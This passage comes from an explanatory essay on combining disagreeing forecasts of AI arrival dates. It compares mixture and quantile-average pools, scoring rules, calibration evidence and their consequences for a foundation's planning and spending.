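The pooler takes each forecaster's density at their crossing point, adds t to each density, takes the harmonic mean and subtracts t again. The crossing points lie at different dates for different forecasters. When t is zero, the result is the harmonic mean from the first section, and as t grows, it approaches the ordinary average of these densities.

The angle depends on the chart's scale, so Taylor and Meng rescale the date axis to unit length. For the two camps, an axis from the short camp's 1% date to the long camp's 99% date covers waits of 1.25 to 80 years. On that axis, the single peak falls in spring 2038 at 0°, early 2038 at 45° and spring 2035 at 80°. The late peak appears only above about 87.7°. At that angle, the lines drop by 32 percentage points a year, and the crossings being averaged are never much more than three years apart. On a log-year axis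 scaled the same way, the curve has more than one peak when the angle exceeds about 81°. Taylor and Meng found a similar threshold, about 85°, for two bell curves three standard deviations apart.

Nearly every angle therefore gives a compromise peak. Although 45° is halfway between the two rules, its result is almost indistinguishable from the quantile average in the middle of the curve.

One extreme forecast can distort the scale further. If a forecaster's curve extends to 1,000 years and the axis stretches to fit it, the same lines for the original two camps are at 89.8°. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng encountered this problem with Covid forecasts, where one outlying curve could stretch the axis far beyond all the others. They instead use a scale of 100 "relative degrees", defined from the mixture's quantiles so that rescaling the axis has no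 effect. On this scale, the late peak appears at roughly 78 if the curves start at 1.25 years.

Taylor and Meng also let the slope vary along the curve, which they call radial averaging. A pooler could average probabilities at early dates, to preserve the short camp's warning, and gradually switch to averaging dates in the far tail. But this adds settings to choose, and both methods are meant to be tuned on past results. For Covid deaths, they found that the best angle for the whole curve was usually 80° to 85°, while the best angle for 95% ranges was 15° to 40°. AI arrival dates have no comparable record, so a pooler would have to guess the angle.

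### Two-stage pooling

None of these rules uses information about who belongs to which camp. Two-stage pooling does. It averages dates within each camp, where differences are more likely to be noise, and then mixes the camps, which may hold rival accounts. The pooler proceeds as follows:

1. Check that everyone is forecasting the same milestone, and sort the forecasters into camps.
2. For each camp, average its members' dates at each probability level to get one curve.
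3. Give each camp a weight, and average the camps' probabilities at each date.

Suppose three short-camp forecasters have median waits of 2, 4 and 6 years, and three long-camp forecasters have medians of 15, 20 and 40 years. All six curves are lognormal with a log-spread of 0.5. Averaging dates within each camp gives a lognormal curve with a median of 4 years for the short camp and 25 years for the long camp. Mixing these two curves equally gives the same mixture as in the worked example, with peaks in early 2030 and early 2046.

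Mixing all six forecasts directly gives only one peak, in early 2029, because the long camp's members are too spread out to form a second peak in calendar years. Both methods give a 34% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, but the direct mixture gives a 12% chance of arrival in 2036–2040, compared with 7% for two-stage pooling. The late peak in two-stage pooling therefore depends on treating the gap between 15 and 40 years as noise. If the forecaster who says 40 has a serious argument that the other two have missed, averaging her dates with theirs hides a third camp.

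The sorting matters even more when someone falls in the middle. Add a seventh forecaster with a median of ten years and the same log-spread. The chance of arrival by the end of 2031 then depends on where the pooler puts her:

| Where the seventh forecaster goes | Camps weighted equally | Camps weighted by headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Short camp | 21% | 24% |
| Long camp | 34% | 29% |
| A camp of her own | 25% | 30% |

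Her forecast is the same in every row. With equal weights, moving her from the long camp to the short one lowers the chance of early arrival by 13 percentage points, because her forecast raises the short camp's median from 4 years to 5.5. Putting her in a camp of her own removes the late peak. The five published forecasts discussed earlier have no obvious dividing line, so a pooler who sorted them into camps by date could produce quite different results.

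Camp weights are just as much a matter of judgement. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the long camp to the short one adds about 6.7 points to the chance of arrival by the end of 2031. Headcounts are a poor guide when they depend on who was recruited to the panel, but weights chosen by the pooler may only reflect which camp she already agrees with. A pooler who both sorts the forecasters and sets the weights after seeing their dates can steer the answer without noticing. It is safer to fix the criteria beforehand and have someone else apply them to the forecasters' written reasons with the dates removed.

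A forecaster in the middle might have a median of ten years because she can't tell which camp's account is right, or because she rejects both. To find out, the pooler can ask when she would expect the milestone if today's methods are enough, when she would expect it if they aren't, and how likely she thinks each case is. If she gives the short camp's curve, the long camp's curve and even odds, her forecast is the mixture from the worked example, which has a median of ten years. Her two conditional curves can then go into the two camps, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 stays at 34%. If she rejects both accounts, she needs a camp of her own.

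## Scoring the two curves against what happens

The arguments so far for one rule or another have depended on what the pooler believes about the camps. A score instead compares a forecast with the date the milestone arrived. With enough scored forecasts, a pooler could see which rule works better without first settling why the forecasters disagree.

### Two ways to score a forecast date

The *logarithmic score* uses only the forecast's density at the actual arrival date y:

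−ln f(y)

The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is the negative natural log of the density a forecast gave to the actual arrival date, so lower is better. Halving that density adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the penalty. The probability the forecast put on nearby dates does not affect the score.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the whole curve. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, writes it as

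E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. E|X − y| is the average distance between the forecast's dates and the actual one. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws keeps the score from punishing honest uncertainty. The result is in years, and a forecaster who names a single date with certainty gets a penalty equal to the number of years she missed by. Near misses therefore cost little.

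Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters minimise the penalty they expect by reporting what they really believe.

The table scores the two pools from the worked example for arrival at the start of four different years.

| Arrival at the start of | Log score, mixture | Log score, quantile average | CRPS, mixture | CRPS, quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.18 | 6.29 | 5.4 years | 8.9 years |
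| 2038 | 4.26 | 2.78 | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 2046 | 4.00 | 3.32 | 5.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 2057 | 4.39 | 4.68 | 10.3 years | 10.2 years |

The quantile average does better on the log score if AI arrives between about September 2033 and early 2053, and on the CRPS if it arrives between summer 2035 and spring 2057. The mixture does better outside those ranges, and much better for early arrivals. Three years out, its density is 11.3% a year, about 60 times the quantile average's 0.19%.

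If AI arrives in 2046, the quantile average scores better than the mixture, even though the mixture keeps the long camp's peak, which falls almost exactly on that year. The mixture gives half its probability to the short camp, so its density in 2046 is only 1.8% a year. The quantile average has a density of 3.6%, as high as the long camp's own curve.

The mixture's density is always at least half that of the better camp, so its log score is never more than 0.69 worse. The quantile average has no such guarantee, and for an arrival in early 2030 its log score is 4.8 worse than the short camp's.

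A single date can flatter either rule, so it helps to average over the dates that might occur. Suppose the arrival date is a random draw from one of three curves:

| Curve the arrival date comes from | Average lead, log score | Average lead, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Short camp's | Mixture by 2.7 | Mixture by 2.6 years |
| Long camp's | Quantile average by 0.01 | Quantile average by 0.4 years |
| Quantile average's own | Quantile average by 0.67 | Quantile average by 1.1 years |

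If the long camp is right, the two rules get almost the same log score, because the mixture puts half its probability on dates that are too early and the quantile average is centred ten years too early.

Suppose a pooler is unsure whether one camp is right, with even odds on which, or the camps have made opposite errors and the quantile average is correct. If she must publish either the mixture or the quantile average, the quantile average has the better expected log score only if she gives the opposite-errors story a probability of at least two-thirds. For the CRPS the threshold is one half, because using the mixture when the quantile average is right worsens the expected score as much as using the quantile average when the mixture is right. Krüger notes that this symmetry holds for a family of scores that includes the CRPS but not the log score.

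The CRPS also depends on the time axis. When time is measured in log-years, the near tie for 2057 becomes a clear win for the quantile average, 0.48 to 0.62. Changing the axis doesn't affect a lead on the log score, because it multiplies both pools' densities at the outcome by the same factor.

### What repeated forecasts show

Scores mean more when they cover many forecasts, and the studies that have compared the two rules this way seem to disagree.

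*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* used probability forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average outperformed the mixture whether the mixture was too wide or too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports that Busetti (2017) found that averaging quantiles beat both the mixture and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases.

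Cooke got nearly the opposite result from 49 expert panels held since 2006. Besides answering the panels' main questions, the 530 experts gave ranges for 580 quantities from their fields whose true values were known. This let him check, for instance, whether about one true value in ten fell outside a pool's 90% ranges. His test calculates how likely a mismatch at least as bad as the one observed would be if the stated percentages were right.

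At the 5% level, the test rejects the quantile average in 28 of the 49 panels and the equally weighted mixture in 2. It would reject two or three of 49 perfectly calibrated pools by chance. In 15 panels, it rejects the quantile average even at the 0.1% level. The quantile average was less accurate in its centre as well as its width. The typical relative error was 0.63 for the averaged medians and 0.43 for the mixture's median.

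These results are less one-sided than they look. Each panel had only 7 to 21 test quantities, too few to show whether a mixture was moderately too wide. The quantile average's curves were also about twice as informative on Cooke's measure, which gives higher scores to more concentrated forecasts. When he multiplied accuracy by informativeness, the two rules had almost the same average score, 0.15 for the mixture and 0.14 for the quantile average. Both usually scored lower than a pool that gave more weight to experts who had done well on the test quantities, but nobody can calculate such weights for AI arrival dates yet.

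### How both findings can hold

Much of the conflict disappears once we account for how wide the forecasters' own curves were. Knüppel and Krüger (2019) illustrate this with an example in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*. An outcome is the sum of three independent quantities, each following a bell curve with variance 1. One forecaster sees the first quantity, another sees the second, and nobody sees the third.

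Each forecaster's error comes from the two quantities she can't see, so an honest forecaster states a variance of 2. Averaging the two central forecasts cancels some of the error, so the average's error has a variance of only 1.5. The quantile average still has the individual forecasts' variance of 2. The mixture also includes the disagreement between the forecasters, which adds 0.5 on average and brings its variance to 2.5. Both pools are therefore too wide, the quantile average by 0.5 and the mixture by 1.

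Suppose the forecasters instead overrate their own knowledge and state smaller variances, without changing their central forecasts:

| Variance each forecaster states | Quantile average | Mixture | Actual variance of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (accurate) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The quantile average has the right width when forecasters are mildly overconfident, and the mixture does when they are severely overconfident. Cooke's experts seem to have been severely overconfident, since only 140 of the 530 passed the test he applied to the pools. But in the economic forecasts, the quantile average won even when the mixture, which is wider, was already too narrow, so the quantile average's shape must also have helped.

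Gneiting and Ranjan prove the general point about the mixture in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). They take the probability that a forecast gave to values up to and including the one that occurred. Over many forecasts by a calibrated forecaster, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. If the curves are too narrow, more of the numbers fall near 0 and 1 and the variance rises, while curves that are too wide lower it.

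The mixture's number is the average of the forecasters' numbers. For an arrival at the start of 2046, the short camp's number is 0.999 and the long camp's is 0.29, so the mixture's is 0.65. An average varies less than the most variable of the numbers in it, unless they are all perfectly correlated. If every forecaster's curves have the right width, the variance of the mixture's number must therefore fall below 1/12, which means the mixture is too wide. This extra width helps when forecasters are overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan think it partly explains why the mixture does well in practice.

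Krüger extends this to the CRPS and related scores. He first proves that the mixture's score equals the average of the forecasters' scores minus a term D that measures how far apart their curves are. For the two camps, D is 3.7 years, whatever the arrival date. If the milestone arrives at the start of 2038, the camps score 5.3 and 9.7, which average 7.5, and the mixture scores 3.8.

He calls a forecaster realistic if her actual penalties match, on average, the penalties expected under her own curves. A mixture of realistic forecasters' curves is underconfident, and its expected penalty exceeds its actual penalty by an average of 2D.

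With realistic forecasters, the quantile average is also generally underconfident on the CRPS, though the expected penalty computed from its own curve is smaller than the mixture's. Krüger considers a stricter standard, under which outcomes follow a forecaster's curve whenever she issues that curve. He proves that, under mild conditions, the quantile average fails this standard even when every forecaster meets it. Mixtures have the same defect, so calibration theory doesn't make either method a safe default.

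By its own curve, the short camp in the example should expect a CRPS penalty of 1.3 years and the long camp 7.8, an average of 4.5. But their two penalties average at least 7.5 whatever the arrival date. If the camps regularly differed by this much, at least one would have to be overconfident. The warning that mixtures of realistic forecasters are too wide therefore can't apply to these camps. If the camps hold rival accounts and each is right half the time, the mixture has exactly the right width.

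### One arrival, decades away

The AI pooler still has no track record to rely on, because a milestone arrives only once. An arrival in early 2030 would be 60 times as probable under the mixture as under the quantile average. That would be strong evidence about those two curves, but much weaker evidence about how to pool the next split panel. An arrival in early 2046 would be only twice as probable under the quantile average as under the mixture.

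Scoring several AI milestones would help, but counting only those that had arrived would bias the early results towards the mixture. If each milestone had a pair of camps like those in the example, every arrival before September 2033 would favour the mixture on the log score. Any milestone that hadn't arrived by the end of 2032 would favour the quantile average, which gives a 96% chance of no arrival by then, compared with the mixture's 60%.

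The existing tests also include little of the kind of disagreement that separates camps. Knüppel and Krüger compared the mixture with a "centred pool", which shifts every forecaster's curve to the same mean before mixing. They first pooled two models of US inflation, where disagreement made up 8% of the mixture's variance one quarter ahead and 11% two quarters ahead. The centred pool scored better at both horizons, but the difference was statistically significant only at two quarters. They then pooled fifteen models of monthly stock returns, where disagreement made up about 0.3% of the variance, and the two pools were indistinguishable.

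In the two-camp example, where disagreement's share is 55%, the centred pool would move the long camp's curve almost twelve years earlier and put about 3% of the pooled probability before January 2027, when the forecast begins. An adjustment that improves inflation forecasts can therefore give impossible results for a split panel.

Two of Cooke's panels come closer to a split into camps, because some of their experts gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap. The quantile average passed his test in one panel, with a p-value of 0.45, but failed in the other, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion. The mixture passed in that second panel, with a p-value of 0.88. The experts in the two panels were about equally informative on average. The panels differed in where the true values fell relative to the experts' ranges, and Cooke points out that nobody could have known that from the forecasts alone.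 Howerton and colleagues did include a sharp split in their simulated epidemics, but they built the possible truths themselves.

The long time horizon is the other obstacle. The inflation and stock tests covered forecasts at most two quarters ahead, and Cooke's experts answered questions that he could check against known values. The choice between the rules depends most on how overconfident forecasters are about dates 20 or 30 years away, and this may differ between the camps. Scoring them on nearer events can give some evidence, but a forecaster could be well calibrated about next year's AI systems and still be far too sure about 2050.

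## Planning for particular dates

Planners have to act before anyone has a track record for forecasts of AI's arrival, but they can work out how much a given decision depends on the choice of pool. A plan's expected value is its payoff at each possible arrival date, multiplied by the probability of that date and added up:

V = ∫ v(x) f(x) dx

Here v(x) is the payoff if AI arrives at date x, and f is the pooled density.

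Suppose a foundation can afford one of three plans. A crash programme to secure today's AI laboratories helps only if AI arrives before 2032. A temporary agency, with staff and funding for five years, helps only if AI arrives in 2036–2040. A research institute that takes ten years to build helps only if AI arrives after 2036. Each plan is worth 100 if it helps and nothing otherwise, so its expected value equals its percentage chance of helping.

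| Plan | Short camp | Long camp | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme (before 2032) | 67 | 0.1 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Temporary agency (2036–2040) | 5 | 10 | 7 | 30 |
| Research institute (after 2036) | 3 | 97 | 50 | 77 |

If success would be worth the same under each plan, the institute comes first under both pools. Under the mixture, the crash programme is a fairly close second and the agency is a poor third. Under the quantile average, the agency is a respectable second and the crash programme is nearly worthless. In practice, success is rarely worth the same under different plans. Under the mixture, the foundation should prefer the crash programme to the institute if the programme's success would be worth more than 1.5 times as much as the institute's. Under the quantile average, it would have to be worth more than 46 times as much.

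Some decisions don't depend on the pool at all. Under the quantile average, a plan's expected value can also be written as

V = ∫ v(Σ wᵢQᵢ(u)) du,

which means averaging the camps' dates at each probability level and then looking up the payoff at the average date. With the mixture, the planner looks up the payoff at each camp's date and averages the payoffs. The two procedures agree whenever the payoff changes by the same amount for every year of delay. A subsidy that costs £1 million a year until AI arrives has an expected cost of £16.4 million under both pools. The pools disagree about plans whose payoffs jump or bend, as they do at a deadline.

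### A bet that both camps refuse

Someone offers the foundation a bet that costs 20 and pays 100 if AI arrives in 2036–2040. The short camp would expect to lose 15 and the long camp 10. A planner using the mixture would refuse the bet, expecting to lose about 13, but one using the quantile average would accept it, expecting to gain 10.

The mixture can never produce this kind of reversal. Its value for any plan is the weighted average of the camps' values,

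V = w V_short + (1 − w) V_long,

so if both camps value one plan above another, the mixture does too, whatever the weights. Economists call the underlying principle the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should as well. A foundation that took the bet would be paying for something that every forecaster it had consulted considered a bad deal.

The quantile average reverses shared preferences only for certain kinds of plan. In the worked example, the short camp gives a higher cumulative probability than the long camp at every date, and the quantile average's cumulative probability always lies between the two. If a plan's payoff only rises or only falls as arrival gets later, as with the crash programme and the institute, its expected value under the quantile average therefore also lies between the camps' values. Reversals arise when the payoff rises and then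 falls, as it does for the agency, a fixed-term treaty, or a factory that takes nine years to build and is obsolete five years later.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The short camp refuses the bet because it expects AI well before 2036, and the long camp refuses because it expects AI well after 2040. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that a group has no good reason to respect a shared preference when its members hold it for different reasons. He thinks this objection is especially strong under uncertainty, where people can disagree about both probabilities and values and still prefer the same option.

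Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each man values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he will want to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both men are at least 85% sure of winning, so both want to fight, although at least one must be badly mistaken. If an onlooker averages their beliefs and gives each man an even chance, the duel is worth −2 to each.

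The duel also shows that the mixture's guarantee can fail when people differ in what they value as well as in what they believe. The onlooker used averaged beliefs, as the mixture does, and rejected something both men wanted. Gilboa and colleagues report that Howard Raiffa described the same thing in 1968 for panels of experts who supply both probabilities and values. All the experts may prefer one option while another scores higher when their probabilities and values are averaged, and Raiffa thought the choice should follow the averages.

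The foundation's bet is different because everyone uses the same payoffs. The camps supply only dates, and the foundation decides what each outcome is worth. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that separates the two cases. Agreement counts only if there is a single belief that would give everyone the same preference if they all held it. The duel fails this test because no single belief can put both men's chances of winning above five in six. Refusing the bet passes, since anyone who gives 2036–2040 less than a 20% chance would refuse it, and both camps' curves put it below that. When everyone has the same payoffs, every shared preference passes.

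Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler start from an even weaker condition, which applies only to plans for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such plans, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition is enough to make the group's probability for any event a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Once further conditions rule out negative weights, this sum is the mixture.

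The quantile average violates even this weaker condition. Both camps give AI a 7.1% chance of arriving between the start of 2035 and the middle of 2039, after a wait of 8 to 12.5 years. Each camp would be indifferent between a ticket that wins a prize if AI arrives in that period and a raffle ticket with a 7.1% chance of winning the same prize. Under the quantile average, the chance of arrival in that period is 27%, so a planner who relied on it would pay more than three times as much for the AI ticket as for the raffle ticket.

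Someone who fully accepts Mongin's objection could reject this example too, since the camps reach their 7.1% for opposite reasons. But rejecting the camps' agreement isn't evidence for 27%. To defend that figure, a planner needs some reason to think AI is more likely to arrive in those years than either camp believes.

Unshared information could give a group a reason to take a bet that every member refuses. *Bayesian social aggregation*, a 2024 article in *Theoretical Economics*, points out that the weaker condition can force a group to follow a preference that all its members would drop if they pooled their private information. Suppose AI will arrive in 2036–2040 if chips run short and AI also speeds up its own development. At the start, each of these looks 10% likely, independently of the other. One forecaster then learns only that chips will run short, and another learns only that AI will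 speed up its own development. Each now gives the period a 10% chance and refuses the bet, although their combined information shows that it is certain to win.

In this example, the planner could discover the truth by asking each forecaster which possibilities they had ruled out. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar, more general point that private information already shows up in what people's beliefs exclude, so a planner who knows those beliefs well enough to apply the condition can also pool the information. Averaging the two forecasters' dates would not reveal the truth, because the quantile average gives the middle years extra probability whether or not anyone has a reason for it. The objection about spurious agreement therefore weakens the case against the quantile average but does not support using it. If the planner has evidence that the camps are making opposite errors,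 she should rely on that evidence and can disregard their shared refusal.

The argument from unanimity also doesn't determine how much weight she should give each camp, but she may not need exact weights. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a society that keeps a set of beliefs, each a weighted average of individual beliefs, so that it respects whatever the individuals agree on. A foundation can do something similar by valuing each plan at every possible camp weight. The agency's value is then always between 5 and 10, which settles the bet at 20 without any decision about weights. The choice between the crash programme and the institute depends only on whether the short camp's weight is above or below 60%.

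### What happens when a planner wants one date

Many planners want a single year to put in a budget and never use the whole curve. The best year depends on how they measure the harm from getting the date wrong.

If the penalty for planning around the wrong date is the square of the miss in years, the best date is the forecast's mean, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. If the penalty is the number of years, the best date is the median. Moving the planned date one day later adds a day to the miss if AI has already arrived and removes a day if it hasn't, so the expected miss is smallest at the date when both are equally likely. If only a near-exact hit counts, the best date is the highest peak.

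Planners often find it worse to be late than early. Suppose each year that AI arrives before preparations are ready costs a, and each year that finished preparations stand idle costs b. Moving the planned date slightly later then adds a × F(d) to the expected cost and saves b × (1 − F(d)), so the best date d satisfies

F(d) = b / (a + b).

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the planner should aim for the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%.

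| Cost of a miss | Best date, mixture | Best date, quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the years missed by | mid-2043 | mid-2043 |
| Years missed by | start of 2037 | mid-2041 |
| Years missed by, with lateness nine times as costly | summer 2029 | summer 2034 |
| The same for anything but a near-exact hit | early 2030 | spring 2038 |

The two pools give the same date only in the first row, and that date isn't near a peak of either curve. In the third row, which is probably closest to a ministry's position, their dates differ by five years.

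Someone who chooses the mixture can still end up planning for an unlikely date by reducing it to its median or mean, which both fall between its peaks. The mixture gives a 6% chance that AI arrives within two years of its median and a 7% chance for its mean, compared with 34% within two years of its early peak. If the foundation times its preparations for the start of 2037, the short camp will think they are 97% likely to be too late, and the long camp will think they are 97% likely to be ready too soon.

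The mixture's median is also unstable, because little probability lies near it. Moving ten percentage points of weight to the short camp shifts the median from the start of 2037 to mid-2033, and moving ten points to the long camp instead shifts it to mid-2042. The same changes move the quantile average's median by only about two years in each direction. A planner who tracks the mixture's median across surveys may therefore see it jump by several years after a small change in the panel's membership.

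Single dates can mislead even when the curve comes from one forecaster and has one peak. In Kokotajlo's forecast, AI is most likely to arrive in the US presidential term that begins in January 2029, but that term has only 35% of the probability. A planner who prepared only for that term would ignore the other 65%, including 28% for the current term. As Ord notes in *Broad Timelines*, such a planner would lose the chance to hedge against an early arrival and to use the extra time if AI arrives late.

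### When a plan for the middle serves both camps

Aiming at the middle is a mistake for plans that work only near their target date. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord gives the example of a town near a volcano. Some experts say the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say it will take ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the eruption is ten years away, the town will regret having only an evacuation plan, so it should prepare for both possibilities. Earthworks due in year five would not help in an early eruption and would be needlessly rushed if the eruption came late.

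A target date between the two peaks looks better when a plan tolerates large misses. Suppose the foundation is setting up an advisory body that will be useful if AI arrives within ten years of a target date, before or after. Under the mixture, the best target is early 2038, even though the density there is close to its lowest between the peaks. The twenty years centred on that date cover nearly all of the short camp's curve and over a third of the long camp's, which gives a 68% chance of including the arrival date. If the plan tolerated only small misses, the best target under the same mixture would be 2030.

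The foundation could also choose a general training scheme for officials, which would be of some use whether AI arrives before 2032 or after 2036, but less useful than the crash programme in the first case and the institute in the second. Under the mixture, the scheme beats the institute if it achieves at least 60% of the specialised plan's payoff in each case. Under the quantile average, it would have to achieve 98%, because the foundation would be giving up value after 2036 to insure against an early arrival that it considered very unlikely.

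### Splitting the money

So far the foundation has funded one plan. Whether it should divide its money among plans depends mostly on how quickly the returns to each plan diminish.

Let s be the share of the budget that goes to the crash programme, with the rest going to the institute. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each pays off, and suppose that spending a share s achieves s^k of the plan's full payoff. The foundation wants to maximise

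p₁s^k + p₂(1 − s)^k.

If k is less than 1, each extra pound achieves less than the one before, and the best split satisfies

s / (1 − s) = (p₁/p₂)^(1/(1−k)).

If k = ½, a quarter of the money achieves half the result. With the mixture's chances of 34% and 50%, the foundation should spend 31% of its budget on the crash programme and 69% on the institute. This split is worth 60, compared with 50 for spending everything on the institute. With the quantile average's chances, the crash programme should get about 0.05% of the budget, which is effectively nothing.

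In this model, if the mixture is right and the foundation splits its money according to the quantile average, it achieves 16% less than it could have. The loss is the same if the quantile average is right and it splits the money according to the mixture. The two losses are equal because k = ½, and they would differ if an early failure were worse than a late one.

When returns are constant or increasing (k is 1 or more), every pound should go to the plan with the higher chance. Many real projects also have a minimum size. If each plan needs at least 60% of the budget to work at all, both will fail if the money is divided equally.

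An organisation that can't usefully divide its own efforts may still belong to a larger group that can. In the interview, Ord warns against everyone making the same bet. He recommends that individuals specialise, while governments and the AI safety community make sure somebody is preparing for every plausible period. In his view, people who can achieve something now should keep doing so, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

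He also criticises people who choose a plan to minimise regret instead of maximising impact. They imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work pointless, but that feeling doesn't show that the work was a bad choice in expectation. In the worked example with constant returns, the foundation would minimise its largest possible shortfall, whichever camp turns out to be right, by spending 40% of its budget on the crash programme. With equal camp weights, that split has an expected value of 43, compared with 50 for funding the institute alone. The split is easier to defend for a planner who has no idea what the camp weights should be, because she can't calculate the expected value she is supposedly giving up.

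### How fast to spend

The foundation can use the same curves to decide how much of its endowment to spend each year. In a simple model, grants do good every year until AI arrives, each doubling of yearly spending adds the same benefit, and any money left at arrival is worthless. Let S(t) = 1 − F(t) be the chance that AI still hasn't arrived after t years, and let c(t) be that year's spending. The foundation maximises

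∫ S(t) ln c(t) dt

without spending more than its endowment and investment returns allow. The solution is to spend, at every moment, a share of the remaining endowment equal to

1 / (expected remaining wait).

This share doesn't depend on how much the investments earn. Higher earnings make waiting more attractive, but they also make the foundation richer, and with this kind of diminishing return the two effects cancel.

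Both pools have a mean wait of 16.4 years, so both imply initially spending 6.1% a year. If AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2032, the short camp has probably been wrong, and the mixture's expected remaining wait rises to 18.1 years. The foundation should then slow its spending to 5.5% a year. Under the quantile average, the foundation has learned very little from those five years, the expected remaining wait has fallen to 11.6 years, and spending should rise to 8.6% a year.

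The agreement at the start depends on the grants doing good each year. If the foundation is instead paying for defences that must be finished before AI arrives, it faces the same problem as the crash programme, whose value differs by a factor of 20 between the pools.

### Slow projects and early arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord concludes that persistent disagreement among experts should lead most people to adopt a wide distribution, because nobody has good grounds for dismissing so many informed people. When planning with such a distribution, he favours hedging against an early arrival by working on early dates somewhat more than their probability alone would justify, since the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this, and that people who already work on AI safety may do too much, though he admits that he can't see everything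 they are working on.

His main example of a slow project is a book. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought there was no time for another, because planning, selling, writing and publishing a book, and then waiting for it to have an effect, takes about five years. But he gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In the interview he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. Even that loss would be small if the project could achieve ten or a hundred times as much as the quicker alternatives. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain their best option about half the time once they have allowed for AI.

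Ord's reasoning holds under either pool. In the worked example, a project that needs five clear years keeps 66% of its value under the mixture and 98% under the quantile average. Even under the mixture, it is therefore worth choosing over an immediate project if it would achieve at least 1.5 times as much. A project that needs ten years must achieve twice as much under the mixture and 1.3 times as much under the quantile average. People who disagree about how to pool forecasts can still agree on whether to write a book or start a doctorate, but not on whether to fund emergency measures.

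A late arrival would also change what is worth doing. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment caused by AI may have made regulation popular. Plans for that world should depend less on today's leaders and laws. He adds that people who talk as if AI will certainly come soon may have lost credibility by then.

One commenter on the essay agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should work on short timelines anyway. He gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, and also easier to plan for because less will have changed. He also claims that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

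Suppose the crash programme keeps some fraction of its value if AI arrives after 2036. How large that fraction must be for the programme to be better than the institute depends on how the forecasts are pooled. Under the mixture, it must exceed 33%, which seems achievable for a programme that trains people or improves security. Under the quantile average, it would have to be 98%. The commenter's advice is therefore plausible for someone who gives the short camp's account a substantial chance of being right, but very hard to justify for someone who accepts the compromise peak.

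Another commenter disputes Ord's view that people in the field already hedge enough against early AI. He says researchers who study problems other than alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. Because this disagreement is about what people are working on, a survey of projects and budgets could settle much of it.

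A given effort may achieve more in some futures than in others, so planning depends on more than the probability of each date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two contributors separately estimated how good the future would be in each scenario if humanity avoided a takeover by AI. By their estimates, preventing a takeover in the 2035 scenario is worth 29% to 54% more than in the 2027 scenario and 58% to 93% more than in the 2045 scenario. The 2027 scenario loses value mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and the 2045 scenario mainly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence.

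The note's recommendations differ by type of work. People who can start reducing the risk of takeover immediately should probably focus on early dates, because more risk is left to remove if AI arrives early. Funders should focus on dates nearer 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. People trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively focus on dates as late as 2045. The note describes several of its inputs as guesses, and its contributors say they could easily have ranked the scenarios differently if they had made the estimates on another day.

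A funder who accepted those figures would still need the forecasts to decide whether to aim for the middle of the 2030s. In the worked example, the mixture makes arrival in 2030 about 5.5 times as likely as arrival in 2035, while the quantile average makes 2035 about 13 times as likely as 2030. An advantage of 29% to 54% for the later date is too small to change either ranking.

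## Publishing the curve and revising it as years pass

The foundation could value each plan under any weighting of the two camps because it had both camps' curves. A reader who has only the pooled curve can't do that, and in 2032 won't be able to tell which camp's forecast has held up better. Anyone who pools forecasts from a split panel should therefore publish each camp's curve and weight along with the pooled curve.

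### What to publish

Readers need the exact milestone, the date on which the forecasters answered, how the pooler sorted them into camps, each camp's curve, the camp weights and the pooling rule. The weights need a sentence of explanation, since a weight of 50% could mean that a camp contains half the respondents or that it has an even chance of being right.

The milestone should include any conditions attached to it. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that the group had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were assuming the opposite. All its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so planners have to allow for delay themselves.

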